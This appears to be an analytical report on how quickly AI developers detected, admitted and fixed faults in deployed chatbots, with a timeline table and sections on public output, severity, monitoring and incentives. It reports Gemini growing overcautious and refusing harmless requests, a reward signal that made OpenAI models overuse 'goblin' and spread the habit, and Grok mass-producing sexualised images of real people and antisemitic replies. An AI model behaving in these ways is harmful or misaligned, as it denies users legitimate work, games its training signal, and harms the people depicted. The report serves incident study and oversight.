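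In late December 2025 people began asking Grok on X to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from 31 December to 8 January in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, and estimated that at least 1.8 million showed sexualised women. X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that on 14 January X barred Grok from undressing real people.

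| Case | Onset | Developer knew by | First admission | Fault stopped or limited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay | 23 March 2016 | Within 16 hours | 25 March at the latest | Within 16 hours |
| Gemini's historical pictures | About 2 Feb 2024 | 21 Feb | 21 Feb | 22 Feb |
| Grok on South Africa | 14 May 2025 | Probably 14 May | 15 May | 14 May |
| GPT-5's switch | 7 Aug 2025 | 8 Aug | 8 Aug | 8 Aug at the latest |
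| Goblins | Nov 2025 or earlier | Nov 2025 (the increase), mid-March 2026 (the problem) | 29 April 2026 | Only partly by 29 April 2026 |
| Grok's sexualised images | Late Dec 2025 | 4 Jan 2026 | About 7 Jan at the latest | Limited on X from 8 Jan, but not in the app or on the website by 22 Jan |

Tay fits nearly every explanation on the list, so it is little help in choosing between them. Each of the other five cases fits poorly with at least one explanation.

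### Public output

Many more people can notice a bad answer when it is public. If one in 100,000 people who see a bad answer posts a complaint that spreads, then in private chats, where each answer has one reader, the first such complaint takes about 100,000 bad answers on average. On a social network where 500 people read each reply, it takes about 200.

This may explain why Gemini's fault took three weeks to discover. Anyone who asked for a picture of the US Founding Fathers could see that the result was wrong, but others saw it only if that person posted it. Once people posted these pictures, Google admitted the fault within hours. Part of the fault may also have developed after launch, since Raghavan wrote that the model became too cautious "over time" and began refusing harmless requests.

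Two other cases show that public output is neither necessary nor sufficient for fast discovery. ChatGPT's answers are private, and a less thorough answer is unlikely to cause a scandal, yet OpenAI knew within a day that GPT-5's switch had failed. Altman called the failure a "sev" on Reddit, meaning a serious engineering incident, so staff had probably been treating it as a component breakdown and did not have to infer it from the quality of the answers. Grok's antisemitic replies were public by 5 July 2025, but xAI says it became aware of them on 8 July.

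### Severity

The harm a fault does has little bearing on how soon anyone notices it. OpenAI measured the goblins, which hurt nobody, within weeks of GPT-5.1's launch. Anthropic took eleven months to find that its safeguards against biological weapons weren't running for contractors. The more serious faults in the first table do tend to have taken longer to notice, but probably because most of them happened where no customer was present.

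Severity should affect how quickly a developer fixes a problem more than how quickly it notices one. In Microsoft's records, low-severity AI incidents took by far the longest to resolve because engineers left them for later. OpenAI did the same with the goblins. But high-severity incidents took longer than medium ones, presumably because they were harder to fix. Grok's sexualised images were among the most harmful outputs in either table, and they continued for days after X knew about them.

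### Affected share

Claude's routing bug gives the best evidence that developers notice a fault sooner when it affects a larger share of requests, because the share changed while the fault, the company and the staff stayed the same. Anthropic did not identify the bug while the share was small, but corrected the routing within six days of the share jumping on 29 August. Other bugs were also producing complaints by then, which may have helped.

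A large share helps only if somebody is measuring. The missing safeguards affected all of the contractors' traffic, and the log stayed empty.

A fault can also be rare overall but common in one place. After GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI broke down ChatGPT's mentions of goblins by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, making them about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. The same breakdown in November might have pointed to the cause, although OpenAI has not published one for that month.

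### Known releases and easy reproduction

A known release gives users a reason to look closely and engineers an obvious cause to check. GPT-5's switch failed on launch day, when both groups were paying attention. But problems also surfaced quickly after two unannounced changes. In May 2025, the public did not know that Grok's prompt had changed. Someone had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Irrelevant replies revealed the change within hours. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, but users complained within a day.

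A fault that begins with a dated release isn't always found quickly. Gemini's pictures were wrong from the feature's launch or soon after, and the Codex start-up fault arrived in a dated release and lasted 99 days.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, IT-Online reported. This let outsiders date July's "politically incorrect" line to the minute. But xAI later blamed old instructions from a different part of its software, which the published prompts did not cover.

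How easily people can reproduce a fault explains how quickly a complaint leads to a diagnosis better than it explains how quickly the first complaint arrives. A request for a picture of the Founding Fathers was enough to trigger Gemini's error, yet three weeks passed without an outcry. After the first pictures appeared, other people could make their own, and Morris says the floodgates opened. OpenAI fixed the Codex fault a day after Fitch showed how to trigger it, and traced the goblins when they returned "in a much more specific and reproducible form".

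### Whether anyone was looking

This explanation accounts for more of the cases in the first table than any other, particularly the faults that no customer could report. It explains why Anthropic found three break-ins quickly once it began to search, and why Claude Code's length limit lasted only a short time.

The corruption bug of August 2025 is a closer comparison, because it reached Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 on the same day but stayed in Sonnet 4 five days longer. The most likely reason is that staff were looking at Opus, though a smaller share of affected responses in Sonnet 4 could also explain the gap.

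Checking for misbehavior can take very little work. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI staff were already checking it for verbal tics when a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words. The company found the rise in mentions of goblins just by counting.

People assigned to look can still miss what they don't suspect, as OpenAI's engineers missed the Codex start-up fault and Anthropic missed a fourth break-in in its July search. Companies also usually assign people after complaints arrive, so the investigation is partly a result of the fault being noticeable, not only a cause of its discovery.

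### Knowing and not acting

xAI did not need better detection to deal with Grok's sexualised images. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge, so the next nine days brought 14 times as many. A simple count would have raised an alarm without anyone having to judge a picture. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had himself set off the surge on 31 December by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

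By 4 January X's safety account was warning people against using Grok to make illegal content. Zeale (2026) reports that xAI acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" but had announced no suspension of the feature by 7 January. The limit imposed on 8 January still let paying users undress people on command, as Futurism noted. If the 1.8 million sexualised images were spread evenly over the nine days, about 800,000 came in the four days between the warning and the limit.

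AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) measured the effect of the restrictions on X. Around half of Grok's images in a sample from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, and by 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10%. X announced its wider ban only on the 14th, so it had probably tightened its filters earlier, although the restriction to paying users could also have changed what people asked for. Grok's app and website still made far more explicit pictures than the bot on X.

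xAI had acted faster before. In July 2025 it disabled Grok's replies three to nine hours after noticing the antisemitic posts. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people a day after admitting the fault.

xAI's incentives may explain why it was slow, but this is a guess. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and X and xAI did not answer questions from Conger and colleagues. A company may also hesitate because it thinks of the problem as misuse by customers, and X's warning of 4 January is consistent with that.

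OpenAI admitted a fault in GPT-5's switch the day after a major launch, but this is weak evidence against the idea that incentives matter, because the admission also suited the company. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) connects users' disappointment with years of high promises, and a broken switch that had already been fixed meant that the model was better than it had looked. xAI's explanations in 2025 were also convenient. In February, after users discovered that a prompt change had stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation, xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee, and in May it blamed an unauthorised change. Companies may find it easier to admit a fault quickly when the cause is brief and lies outside the model, though three examples from two companies are only limited support.

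OpenAI was slow to investigate the word "goblin" because it seemed too whimsical to pursue, although the company had an accurate count in November and no obvious reason to doubt it. It was reasonable to think the word itself unimportant, but OpenAI misjudged its cause. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had scored replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI later audited, and the habit had spread to replies to users who never chose that personality.

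OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Staff noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction not to talk about goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were relevant. Willison (2026) quoted that instruction on 28 April, a day before OpenAI published its explanation.

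The detection lag for the goblins is a few weeks if the November count marks awareness, but about four months if awareness means deciding that something was really wrong, as it does in this report. A better monitor would not have shortened the four months much, because OpenAI already had the November count and had decided the problem could wait.
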